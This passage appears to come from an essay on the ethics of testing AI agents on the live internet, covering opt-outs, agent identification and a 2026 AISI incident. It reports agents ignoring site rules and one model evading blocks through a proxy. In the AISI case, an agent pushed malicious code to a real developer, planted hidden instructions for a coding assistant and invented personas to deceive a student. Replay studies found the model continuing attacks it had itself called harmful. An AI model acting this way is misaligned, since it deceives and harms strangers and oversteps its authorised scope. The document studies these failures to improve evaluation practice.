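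The reply therefore supports sending checked reports at a pace the project can manage, but not sending whatever an agent produces during a test. By May, Anthropic and outside security firms had carefully assessed 1,752 of the more serious findings from Anthropic's scans of open-source software, and 90.6% proved valid. At that rate, a 20-minute check is worthwhile if a valid report is worth about 22 minutes. Checking reports beforehand takes the sender's time, which is fair because the sender chose to run the agent.

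Once the team has confirmed a serious vulnerability, it should report it privately at once, even if it has reached its limit on reports, because attackers can use the same tools to find it. If the maintainers need time to fix it, the team should hold back its less urgent reports.

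## Identifying the agent and honouring opt-outs

An operator can ask a team to slow down or stop only if she can find out who is sending the traffic. Evaluators can copy most of the methods that measurement researchers use to make themselves easy to find. But an agent may also write messages, open accounts and reach a site by a route nobody planned.

### How an operator finds the sender of a probe

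An administrator who notices an unexpected packet in her logs can look up its source address in three places. Reverse DNS turns the address into a name, so a researcher can choose an informative one, such as research-scan.example.net. A web page at the same address can describe the study and explain how to opt out. The registry that allocated the address also keeps a WHOIS record with a contact for complaints.

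One researcher whom Amin and colleagues interviewed said that most scanners on the internet lack a complete registry record. Another described operators who mistook research for an attack and blocked a whole university's addresses.

*Attribution of Internet Probes*, by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, proposes a common format for identifying who sent a probe. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published the proposal in November 2023 as RFC 9511. The sender puts a short text file called probing.txt in a fixed place on a website. The file gives a contact, an expiry date, the team's preferred languages and a one-line description of the probes.

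The administrator can find this file in two ways. With the out-of-band method, she looks up the name that belongs to the packet's source address and opens probing.txt on that site, or at the address itself. With the in-band method, the sender puts the file's location, an email address or a phone number inside the packet. This helps when the source address doesn't lead back to the researcher, such as when the probe comes from a volunteer's device.

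The out-of-band method leaves the probe unchanged, but the sender needs a web server that others can find from the source address. An in-band label can change the measurement, because some equipment discards packets with unexpected contents. The Linux kernel, for instance, has dropped one kind of labelled packet since version 3.5.

Neither method proves who sent a probe. An attacker could put someone else's phone number in a packet, and that person would get the complaints. If the sender uses both methods, the administrator can at least compare the label with the lookup result. Vyncke and colleagues advise anyone who can't confirm a label to treat the traffic as unlabelled.

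### Turning a request into a lasting exclusion

Once the administrator has found a contact, she may ask the team to leave her network alone. Amin and colleagues' interviewees stop scanning a network immediately when its operator complains, and one of them wanted standard guidelines for handling opt-outs. An evaluation team should write its own procedure before launch, because several people and many agents will have to follow it. Four steps would cover most cases:

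1. **Receive the request.** Every published contact should lead to one inbox that somebody reads whenever agents are running. That person pauses traffic to the target before writing a reply.
2. **Check what the requester controls.** For a single website, an email from an address at the same domain is usually enough. For a large block of addresses, the team can write to the contact in the registry record. It should keep the pause in place while it checks, since a mistaken exclusion costs only a little data.
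3. **Record the refusal.** The entry should list the domain names, addresses and accounts it covers, the date, and whether the person refused all contact or only some actions.
4. **Keep it.** The team loads the list into the gateway that carries all its agents' traffic, then tries to reach an excluded site to check that the block works.

An agent's prompt is a poor place to keep the opt-out list, because agents may ignore instructions they read many hours earlier. The team should store each site's name and look up its current address before each run. If the list holds only addresses and a restaurant moves its website to a new host, the exclusion will no longer cover the restaurant and will block whoever uses the old address next. The exclusion should also remain in force after the project ends, since the restaurant's owner has no reason to care which model the team is testing.

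### User-agent strings and robots.txt

A web request carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. An evaluator can use it to name their team and give the address of a contact page. The string is easy to add, and a site can easily search its logs for it, but anyone can copy it.

A site can use a text file called robots.txt to list which parts of the site each crawler may fetch. A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. The site can write one rule for all crawlers or address some by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The IETF published the format in 2022 as RFC 9309, a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of its standards track. The file works only if the crawler's owner chooses to obey it, because it doesn't block access.

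Robots.txt also covers only part of what an agent does. A restaurant can use it to keep crawlers off its booking page, but not to block fake bookings while accepting real ones. It has no effect on emails or phone calls. People dispute whether it applies to an agent that visits a site for a user. A site that allows crawlers in robots.txt may still forbid scraping (automated collection) in its terms of service.

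### Whether agents follow the rules they read

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested how agents respond to both kinds of rule. They collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the most visited English-language sites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in at least one of the two documents, and the other 269 did not explicitly prohibit it.

The researchers gave six models a tool for fetching pages and asked each to scrape every site's landing page. They varied the request in eight ways, from a plain instruction to one that included the site's rules and a legal warning. An agent counted as compliant if it fetched nothing from a prohibited site except the rules themselves. In a separate experiment, 180 people each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 sites, under three of the eight conditions.

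The table shows how often each model, and the human participants, left prohibited sites alone.

| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Full rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
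| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Claude's 99.7% refusal rate on sites that prohibited scraping is weaker evidence that it honours opt-outs than it seems. When told to ignore the rules, Claude also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites without a prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request. People were overcautious too, declining to scrape 38.9% of the sites without a prohibition after a plain request.

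Agents often read a site's rules and then broke them. When GPT-5.2 received links, it opened every robots.txt file and 82.8% of the terms, but complied only 14.2% of the time. In a sample of violations that agents had explained, Imperial and colleagues found that 69.7% involved an agent finding no restriction in robots.txt and disregarding the terms. In another 18.5%, the agent had misread the terms as permission. This matters because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites that prohibited scraping (63%) did so only in their terms.

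GPT-5.2 did much better when it only had to read the rules. The researchers also used it to label the sites, and its labels matched their own for 97.9% of the terms and 98.9% of the robots.txt files they checked. An evaluator could therefore have one model classify a site's rules, have a person check the doubtful cases, and open the gateway only to sites that permit the visit. The agent doing the task would not have to decide whether a visit is permitted.

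The results come from single attempts at a very simple task, with models that developers have since replaced. The labels are also slightly too strict, because Imperial and colleagues counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if it named an AI company's crawler, but their own agents identified themselves as "AcademicResearchBot/1.0". A site that blocks only Anthropic's ClaudeBot does not prohibit those agents. This could affect at most the 101 sites whose only prohibition was in robots.txt.

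The test itself sent agents to sites that had prohibited such visits. With six models and eight prompts, each site received 48 visits of up to five fetches each. The researchers kept the load low by waiting two seconds between requests, and their label let operators recognize and block the traffic. But in the human experiment they showed people saved pages, so no site received any traffic. They could have given the agents saved pages too and recorded which ones each agent tried to open.

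GPT-5.2 also bypassed the identification on 409 sites by fetching their pages through an outside service that reads websites on a visitor's behalf. Some of those sites had first blocked the model. A site's operator would see the service's address instead of the evaluator's. A gateway that blocks only excluded sites would not stop an agent from reaching them this way, so it should also block such services.

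### Signed requests

Because anyone can copy a user-agent string, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests. The method relies on a pair of matching cryptographic keys:

1. The evaluator publishes one key at a fixed web address and keeps the other private.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to produce a signature. The signature covers the name of the site and the address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
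3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature against it.
4. If they match, the site can recognize later requests signed under the same address, and can limit or block them even if they come from new machines.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds the private key matching a public key published at that address, but not that the sender is honest or has permission to do anything. Someone who intercepts a signature that covers only the site's name can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Their proposal also lets the signature cover a request's contents, but doesn't require it. An evaluator whose agent submits forms should use this option, because otherwise someone could attach a copied signature to a different booking.

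A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent's owner publish the agent's purpose and expected request rate along with its keys. Site operators could then compare the traffic they see with what the owner published.

### Preferences about AI use

Another group at the IETF is working on a way for sites to state how AI developers may use their content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft, has two categories of use, search and training generative models. A site can allow or disallow each, and its preference counts as unknown if it does neither. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. Recipients of a preference decide whether to follow it.

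Neither category covers an agent that opens a page and acts on it. The preferences matter to an evaluator mainly after the test, because transcripts of runs contain the pages the agent read. A developer that trains a model on those transcripts may also be training it on pages from a site that refused such training.

The IETF group working on how publishers express preferences for AI crawlers expected to finish in 2025. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reported an unexpected response when the group asked for final comments that September. The group did not reach consensus, and at a meeting in March 2026 the IETF chairs proposed cutting the disputed terms to get a minimal version.

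| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9511 | Labels for measurement probes | Published in 2023 for information, not as a standard |
| RFC 9309 | Robots.txt | Proposed Standard since 2022 |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests | Working group draft of 1 September 2026, intended as a standard |
| AI preference vocabulary | Preferences on training and search | Working group draft of 19 August 2026, marked as lacking consensus |

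### Who chose the opt-out

Sites already refuse AI training by blocking particular crawlers or by adding a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) investigated who makes that choice. He crawled about 3.4 million working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and compared their robots.txt files with the templates that hosting companies and online shop platforms write for their customers.

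The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Company defaults produced between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet, a shop platform whose settings disallow AI training unless the owner changes them. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%.

When platforms opted sites out by default, the opt-out covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites. When owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Lawenda calls the default opt-outs "delegated consent" because a company sends the signal on its customers' behalf. He did not survey the owners, so some may have seen the default and agreed with it.

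An evaluator should honour an opt-out even if the owner may not have chosen it, because an outsider usually can't tell whether she left the setting alone out of ignorance or because she liked it. An evaluator also has reason not to treat a missing opt-out as permission, since most owners never touch optional settings.

The choice of sample can also lead researchers to undercount refusals. Researchers often take lists of websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it seldom appear on the lists. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 2.94% of the working sites on Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 4.78% of the working sites not on it. Evaluators who report how many sites refused their agent should say where their list of sites came from.

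### Tracing an unlabelled agent

If an unlabelled agent causes harm, the victim may not know whom to contact. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two companies made the connection only after each had begun its own investigation.

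One proposal is to trace an agent through the company that hosts its language model. An authorized investigator places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a reply to its message. The investigator notes the time and asks the hosting company to search its logs for that marker within a short window. The company can then identify the session and the customer's account without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

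The simplest marker is a unique code. In tests with conversations and practice hacking tasks, the search found every planted code. However, some agents summarize a page before their main model reads it, which can remove the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested combinations of five ordinary features, such as a page's purpose and style. They counted a session as a match if it contained enough of these features.

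| Type of session | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Practice hacking tasks | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of mistaken matches can produce a long list of suspects. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% rate would flag about 150 of them. For web pages, requiring all five features instead of four reduced mistaken matches to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. The hosting company would need to investigate further before suspending anyone's account.

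The researchers used synthetic conversations, saved web pages and practice tasks, not a hosting company's real logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method can't trace a model that someone runs on their own machines.

Evaluators can make tracing unnecessary for their own agents by having the gateway record the time, destination and run number of every request. They can then tell an operator who asks about traffic at a given time whether their agents were responsible.

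### Rules for cases the standards miss

An agent can lose its label by changing accounts or addresses. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing in their protocol stops an agent from abandoning one identity and starting another. In the 2026 incidents, agents registered accounts that no contact page could have listed. The gateway should therefore add the label and signature itself, using fixed addresses and a key that the agent can't reach. If a task needs accounts, the team should open them beforehand and list them on its contact page. The team should treat a block as a refusal and stop the agent from trying again under another identity.

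Opt-outs also don't easily pass from one evaluator to another. An operator who refuses one evaluator may hear from another the next week, and Meunier and Major's protocol gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent. A company can at least keep one exclusion list for all its teams and require its testing partners to use it. It can also ask each person who opts out whether it may pass the refusal on to other evaluators. For web pages, it can tell operators how to state the refusal in robots.txt, where every evaluator can read it. These steps would not bind evaluators who don't take part.

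Identifying the agent may change what the team is trying to measure. A restaurant's site might show a labelled agent a CAPTCHA. The team should still keep the label and report how many sites blocked the agent. To measure the label's effect, the team can ask some site owners to accept both labelled and unlabelled visits. An agent that sees its own label might also realize it is in a test. The gateway can make this less likely by adding the label after the request leaves the agent's machine.

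*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's owner and reveal it when someone needs redress. Sites would then have less opportunity to treat a well-known evaluator differently. But a site operator whose server had crashed would have to go through the intermediary to reach the person who could stop the agent. The paper leaves open how such a service would work, so a direct contact is safer for now.

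Opt-outs are hardest to honour for people who receive messages, because they have no equivalent of robots.txt to turn agents away in advance. GitHub lets maintainers turn off pull requests, but that blocks only one kind of message on one site. The agent's first message should say that an AI wrote it, name the team and explain how to refuse further contact. One refusal should apply to every agent and account the team runs, and the agents should not send reminders to someone who hasn't replied. These rules still don't protect recipients from the first message, which they have to read before they can opt out.

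## Tests that reach people who never agreed to take part

If an agent's message hides who sent it, the recipient may not know they are part of a test and can refuse. Researchers who study people sometimes mislead them on purpose, but have rules about when this is allowed. In July 2026, an agent being tested at AISI invented two people to win an argument with a real person, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

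### When a test of systems becomes a test of people

Under the Common Rule, a researcher who messages people to obtain data about them is studying human subjects. Suppose an evaluator lets an agent send 200 bug reports to open-source projects. If she counts how many reports the maintainers accept, instead of having her own staff grade them, she is testing the maintainers as well as the agent, because each acceptance depends on how carefully somebody read the report.

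A rough way to tell whether a test reaches people is to ask whether the result could change with a different person at the other end. An agent that reads a restaurant's menu gets the same menu whoever is on duty. An agent that tries to talk a host into holding a table after closing time might succeed with one host and fail with a stricter one.

A test that measures nothing about people can still involve them. AISI wanted to know whether agents could find a hidden string in a simulated network, and the test was not supposed to depend on any stranger's decision. A maintainer whom the agent deceived along the way might not count as a human subject, because AISI was not seeking data about maintainers. *The Menlo Report* still covers that maintainer, because its broader criterion is whether the research could harm humans.

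### When researchers may deceive

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if a study has significant expected value and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data.

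The Common Rule lets a review board waive or alter consent if the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The risk must also be minimal, no greater than people face in daily life or routine examinations. Where appropriate, researchers must tell the subjects afterwards what happened.

Suppose a team wants to know whether restaurant hosts can tell an agent's phone call from a person's. A host who knows a call is a test will listen differently, so the team has a case for hiding which calls come from the agent, but not for hiding that the study exists. It could ask the hosts beforehand whether they would accept a few disguised calls during the spring. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller call this authorized deception, because people agree to be misled without knowing when or how.

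The explanation afterwards is called debriefing. In 1976, the psychologist David Holmes divided it into two tasks. Dehoaxing convinces people that what they were told was false, while desensitizing helps them deal with what they learned or came to believe about themselves. For example, a host who failed to spot the agent might need to hear that most hosts failed too.

### Flawed patches for Linux

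In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent three flawed patches, under false names, to the volunteers and professionals who maintain the Linux kernel. Each patch appeared to fix a small problem but was meant to introduce a vulnerability, to test whether reviewers would notice. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked acceptable, the researchers pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version so that the flawed one would not be merged. They described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021).

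Wu and Lu did not seek ethics review beforehand because they thought they were studying a process. The university's review board later ruled that the study was not human research and issued an exemption letter. That ruling is hard to defend, because each trial tested whether a particular person would spot a flaw, and a more suspicious person would have changed the result.

The researchers argued that asking permission would have alerted the maintainers. But they could have asked a few senior maintainers, who could have agreed on behalf of the rest and kept the test secret, much as a company's managers approve a penetration test without warning every employee. The senior maintainers might have refused.

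The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the research group submitted patches that looked useless or wrong. The researchers said the patches came from a new code-checking tool and had nothing to do with the earlier study. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, no longer believed them. He banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its past ones. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. In their withdrawal letter, they wrote that it was inappropriate and hurtful to study the community without its knowledge, and that they did not want the paper to stand as a model for research.

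Developers then rechecked 435 of the university's contributions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May that the great majority were correct and 39 needed fixing. It also found that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch from the 2020 experiment. So the flawed patches did no technical damage. Most of the harm came from the loss of trust, because reviewers could no longer assume good faith from anyone at the university, including students who had never heard of the study.

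### AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a larger deception from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to commenters who persuade them. The researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary users. The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-generated text.

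Some accounts claimed experiences that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent, and said it did not need to worry about the ethics.

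The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as a human baseline. The false identities make that figure hard to interpret, because a reader who conceded to a supposed abuse survivor may have done so out of respect for the experience rather than because of the argument.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. The researchers defended the work, saying that somebody had read every comment before posting it and that the topic was important enough to justify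 breaking the rule.

Many members were furious, and the moderators filed a complaint. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university at first considered the risks minimal and did not want to suppress the findings. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers eventually decided not to publish.

Zurich's case for necessity was stronger than Minnesota's in one respect, since people may well argue differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. However, the team could have recruited volunteers to debate on a private copy of the forum, knowing that some of the other users might be AI, though this would have lost some realism. The team could also have studied any version of the research question without having a model pretend to be a rape survivor.

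### What AISI's agent did

AISI's 122 runs used two versions of a cyber range. Ten of the runs had incidents, with a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all separate lapses.

The agent had tried and failed to get into the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that some agents on the newer, harder range had received the instructions for the older one. While searching for another route, this agent found a real developer with two small open-source projects. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the exercise's records. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the projects would give it control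 of its target.

It submitted a malicious change to one of the two projects, a network scanning program called myNetwork. On the other, it posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. It also emailed the developer and one other person, sometimes attaching malicious files.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the change before the developer accepted it. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with, according to a Reuters interview in Carrier Management (2026). Demir publicly warned that the code was a trap. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then edited it and claimed that the suspicious part had been left in by accident after private testing. It opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany,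 who said she had reviewed the change herself and wanted it accepted.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot about it, and both confirmed his suspicion. The developer then rejected the change for security reasons. AISI says the agent considered adopting a new identity to continue.

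On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour. They had been relying on general security monitoring, which was not designed to track an agent's actions during an evaluation.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to failure and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Demir may not have been harmed either, by the narrow definition that measurement researchers use. A board that reviews research on people would take a different view, because two invented colleagues had publicly told him he was wrong when he was right, and he lost time and confidence over it.

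### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, AISI (2026) released a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software regularly replaces the transcript with a summary from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They corrected wording that described real people as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence, and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access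 supplied the results of its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. With so few replays, the true share in which it would stop could still be about 11%.

When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 directly at the same point, it usually answered, after about four clarifications, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, showed this gap between answers and actions to some degree. The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos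 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Ordering Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better than giving it more information. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. One of the 16 had already stated that the developers were outside the authorized targets, so the model had continued despite having that information. Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident followed a similar pattern.

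However, the edited summaries still listed the malicious change among the agent's next steps, even with a note that it would not help. Some of the persistence may therefore come from following what looked like an approved plan. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about the model's regard for strangers, but agents on long tasks routinely read summaries of this kind.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human developers have such files. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real outsider, so this outsider must be part of the exercise. All 15 arguments favoured continuing. Mythos 5 also grew more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went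 on, although the evidence it saw mostly suggested the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not test this without details of the training.

To find out how common the behaviour is, they then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a tempting outsider.

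| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
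| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped at practical obstacles and may go further when there are fewer of them. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before its runs ended, so its rate may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

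### Anthropic's view of the same transcripts

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's first public comment, which was about the need for a broader conversation on testing capable agents. Anthropic was blunter about the model in its October assessment, where it called the invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

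Anthropic and AISI exchanged findings but wrote separate reports. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree on whether later Claude models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. AISI's researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while the newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often.

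AISI's caution is the safer guide for an evaluator deciding what to allow. If the newer models behave well because they suspect a test, they are most likely to misbehave in a realistic exercise on the live internet.

### A deception that nobody chose

The researchers in Minnesota and Zurich decided to deceive people and chose whom to deceive. AISI made no such decision. It had not told the agent to mislead anyone, and it says it did not anticipate that an agent would use its internet access against real people. This makes AISI less blameworthy than a team that sets out to fool strangers, but it also left the strangers with less protection. Wu and Lu could withdraw a patch as soon as somebody approved it, and the Zurich team read its comments before posting them. No one at AISI was following Demir's argument with the agent, so no one would have been ready to warn the developer if they had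 accepted the change.

The rules for deception can't settle such a case after the fact. AISI's test met none of the conditions, since the lies were not needed to answer its research question and no board had weighed them. A board could hardly have done so, because nobody had proposed the lies.

Negligence is a more natural charge. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' safeguards, and it had not told the agent to leave people alone. AISI says in its defence that such settings were common practice and that it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed such an instruction.

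Common practice is a weak defence when a whole field may be careless. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned of. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because an entire trade can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

Whether the precaution was obvious in July depends on what AISI could have foreseen. It had to ask what a persistent agent with an email account might do when it got stuck, not predict an imaginary engineer in Germany. AISI was unusually well placed to ask this, since by its own account it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. An institute that tests for deception should allow for it when designing the test. Still, AISI had never seen a model do this to real people, which is a fair partial excuse.

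Later evaluators cannot use ignorance as an excuse. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first organization to have such an incident could say it did not know. Kajunju was discussing US hacking law, which requires prosecutors to show that the unauthorized access was knowing, and other lawyers doubt that the argument would succeed in court. The argument is sound as a matter of research ethics, because a team that repeated AISI's July test on the same terms would know that somebody would probably be deceived, even if it did not know who or how.

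A team whose test deceives people who never agreed to take part has in effect decided to run a deception study, and it should have to meet the conditions for one. It would probably fail the minimal-risk condition, because it can't limit what the agent might say. The team could instead set up its own software project and hire experienced maintainers, telling them beforehand that some contributors may be AI agents and some contributions may be malicious. That would be authorized deception, and the maintainers would know whom to call.

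This standard need not treat every accident as an experiment on people if its demands grow with the probability that an agent will reach a stranger. When that probability is one in a million, ordinary precautions are enough, just as a driver doesn't need the consent of every pedestrian. At 8% per run, they are not enough, because strangers are a foreseeable part of the test.

Evaluators have a duty to tell people afterwards even when the evaluators were not at fault. A driver whose brakes fail through no fault of her own still has to stop and give her name. An evaluator has an even stronger reason to come forward, because it holds the transcripts and may be the only party that knows a machine was involved. Demir, for example, thought the agent was a person because it was lying to him.

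### What debriefing would require

A researcher in an ordinary study has a list of participants to debrief, but an evaluator has to make one from the transcripts after an incident. The list should include everyone the agent wrote to, people like Demir who stepped in without being chosen by the agent, and anyone who had to do work because of the agent, such as whoever dealt with the sensitive form that Claude submitted in Anthropic's tests. By the time AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, it had worked with GitHub to notify the users involved.

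Evaluators should base how soon they notify people on the danger those people face, without waiting for the investigation to finish. A recipient who still has a malicious file needs to know within hours, even if the evaluator can't yet explain why the agent sent it. The evaluator can provide a fuller account later.

The message has to correct specific false beliefs. Demir needed to know that both accounts belonged to one AI agent, that the code was malicious and that he had been right. Telling him he had been right is what Holmes calls desensitizing, and a general apology would leave it out. The evaluator should also expect disbelief, because an email from a government laboratory about a runaway AI may look like another trick to someone who has just dealt with two fake engineers. The email should come from an official address, and the organization should confirm it on its own website.

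Letting people withdraw their data is harder. Demir's words are in the transcripts that AISI and Anthropic have studied and that AISI is sharing with METR, and deleting them would damage the investigation. The two organizations let a small number of researchers see the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies, which is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator could also promise not to train models on a person's messages without asking.

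Redaction can also deprive the people it protects of credit. AISI's first report left out Demir's name, and its opening summary credited a human maintainer with catching the code. Demir, a student who could not get an internship, might have wanted the credit. Reuters later confirmed his account through archived GitHub messages, so an evaluator can't promise anonymity to anyone who took part in a public thread, but it can ask them before publication whether they want to be named.

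The list will never include everyone affected, since other users may have read the exchange, believed Lena Brandt and thought less of Demir. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, which protects new visitors but doesn't correct what earlier ones believed. A short notice in the same thread, identifying the fake accounts and who had run them, would reach at least those who came back.

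## Stopping a run, repairing harm and telling those affected

Correcting what people believe is only part of the repair after an agent harms strangers. The agent may also have copied private files or left a program on someone's server, and it may still be running. The team will have to act quickly, so it should agree on a procedure before launch:

1. Write down the events that will end a run, called stop conditions.
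2. Give someone on duty the power to halt every run.
3. Log every action that reaches an outside system.
4. Remove what the agent left behind.
5. Notify the people affected.
6. Delete the data that the agent took.
7. Publish a report.

The first three steps have to be in place before the first run. The others overlap, and the team should send the first notice while it is still cleaning up.

### Why complaints are not enough

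Measurement researchers follow a shorter procedure, which is to stop as soon as an operator complains. This works fairly well for a scan, because a scan has a return address and usually does no further harm once it stops. But it relies on victims noticing, and the man who kept rebooting his mail server did not.

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how the rule can fail. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion but didn't know whom to complain to. Services Australia, a government agency, noticed nothing and heard about its break-in from OpenAI 12 weeks later. Neither sent OpenAI a complaint that could have stopped the agents.

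### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The intruder appeared to be a swarm of AI agents, but Hugging Face could not tell which model powered them or who ran them.

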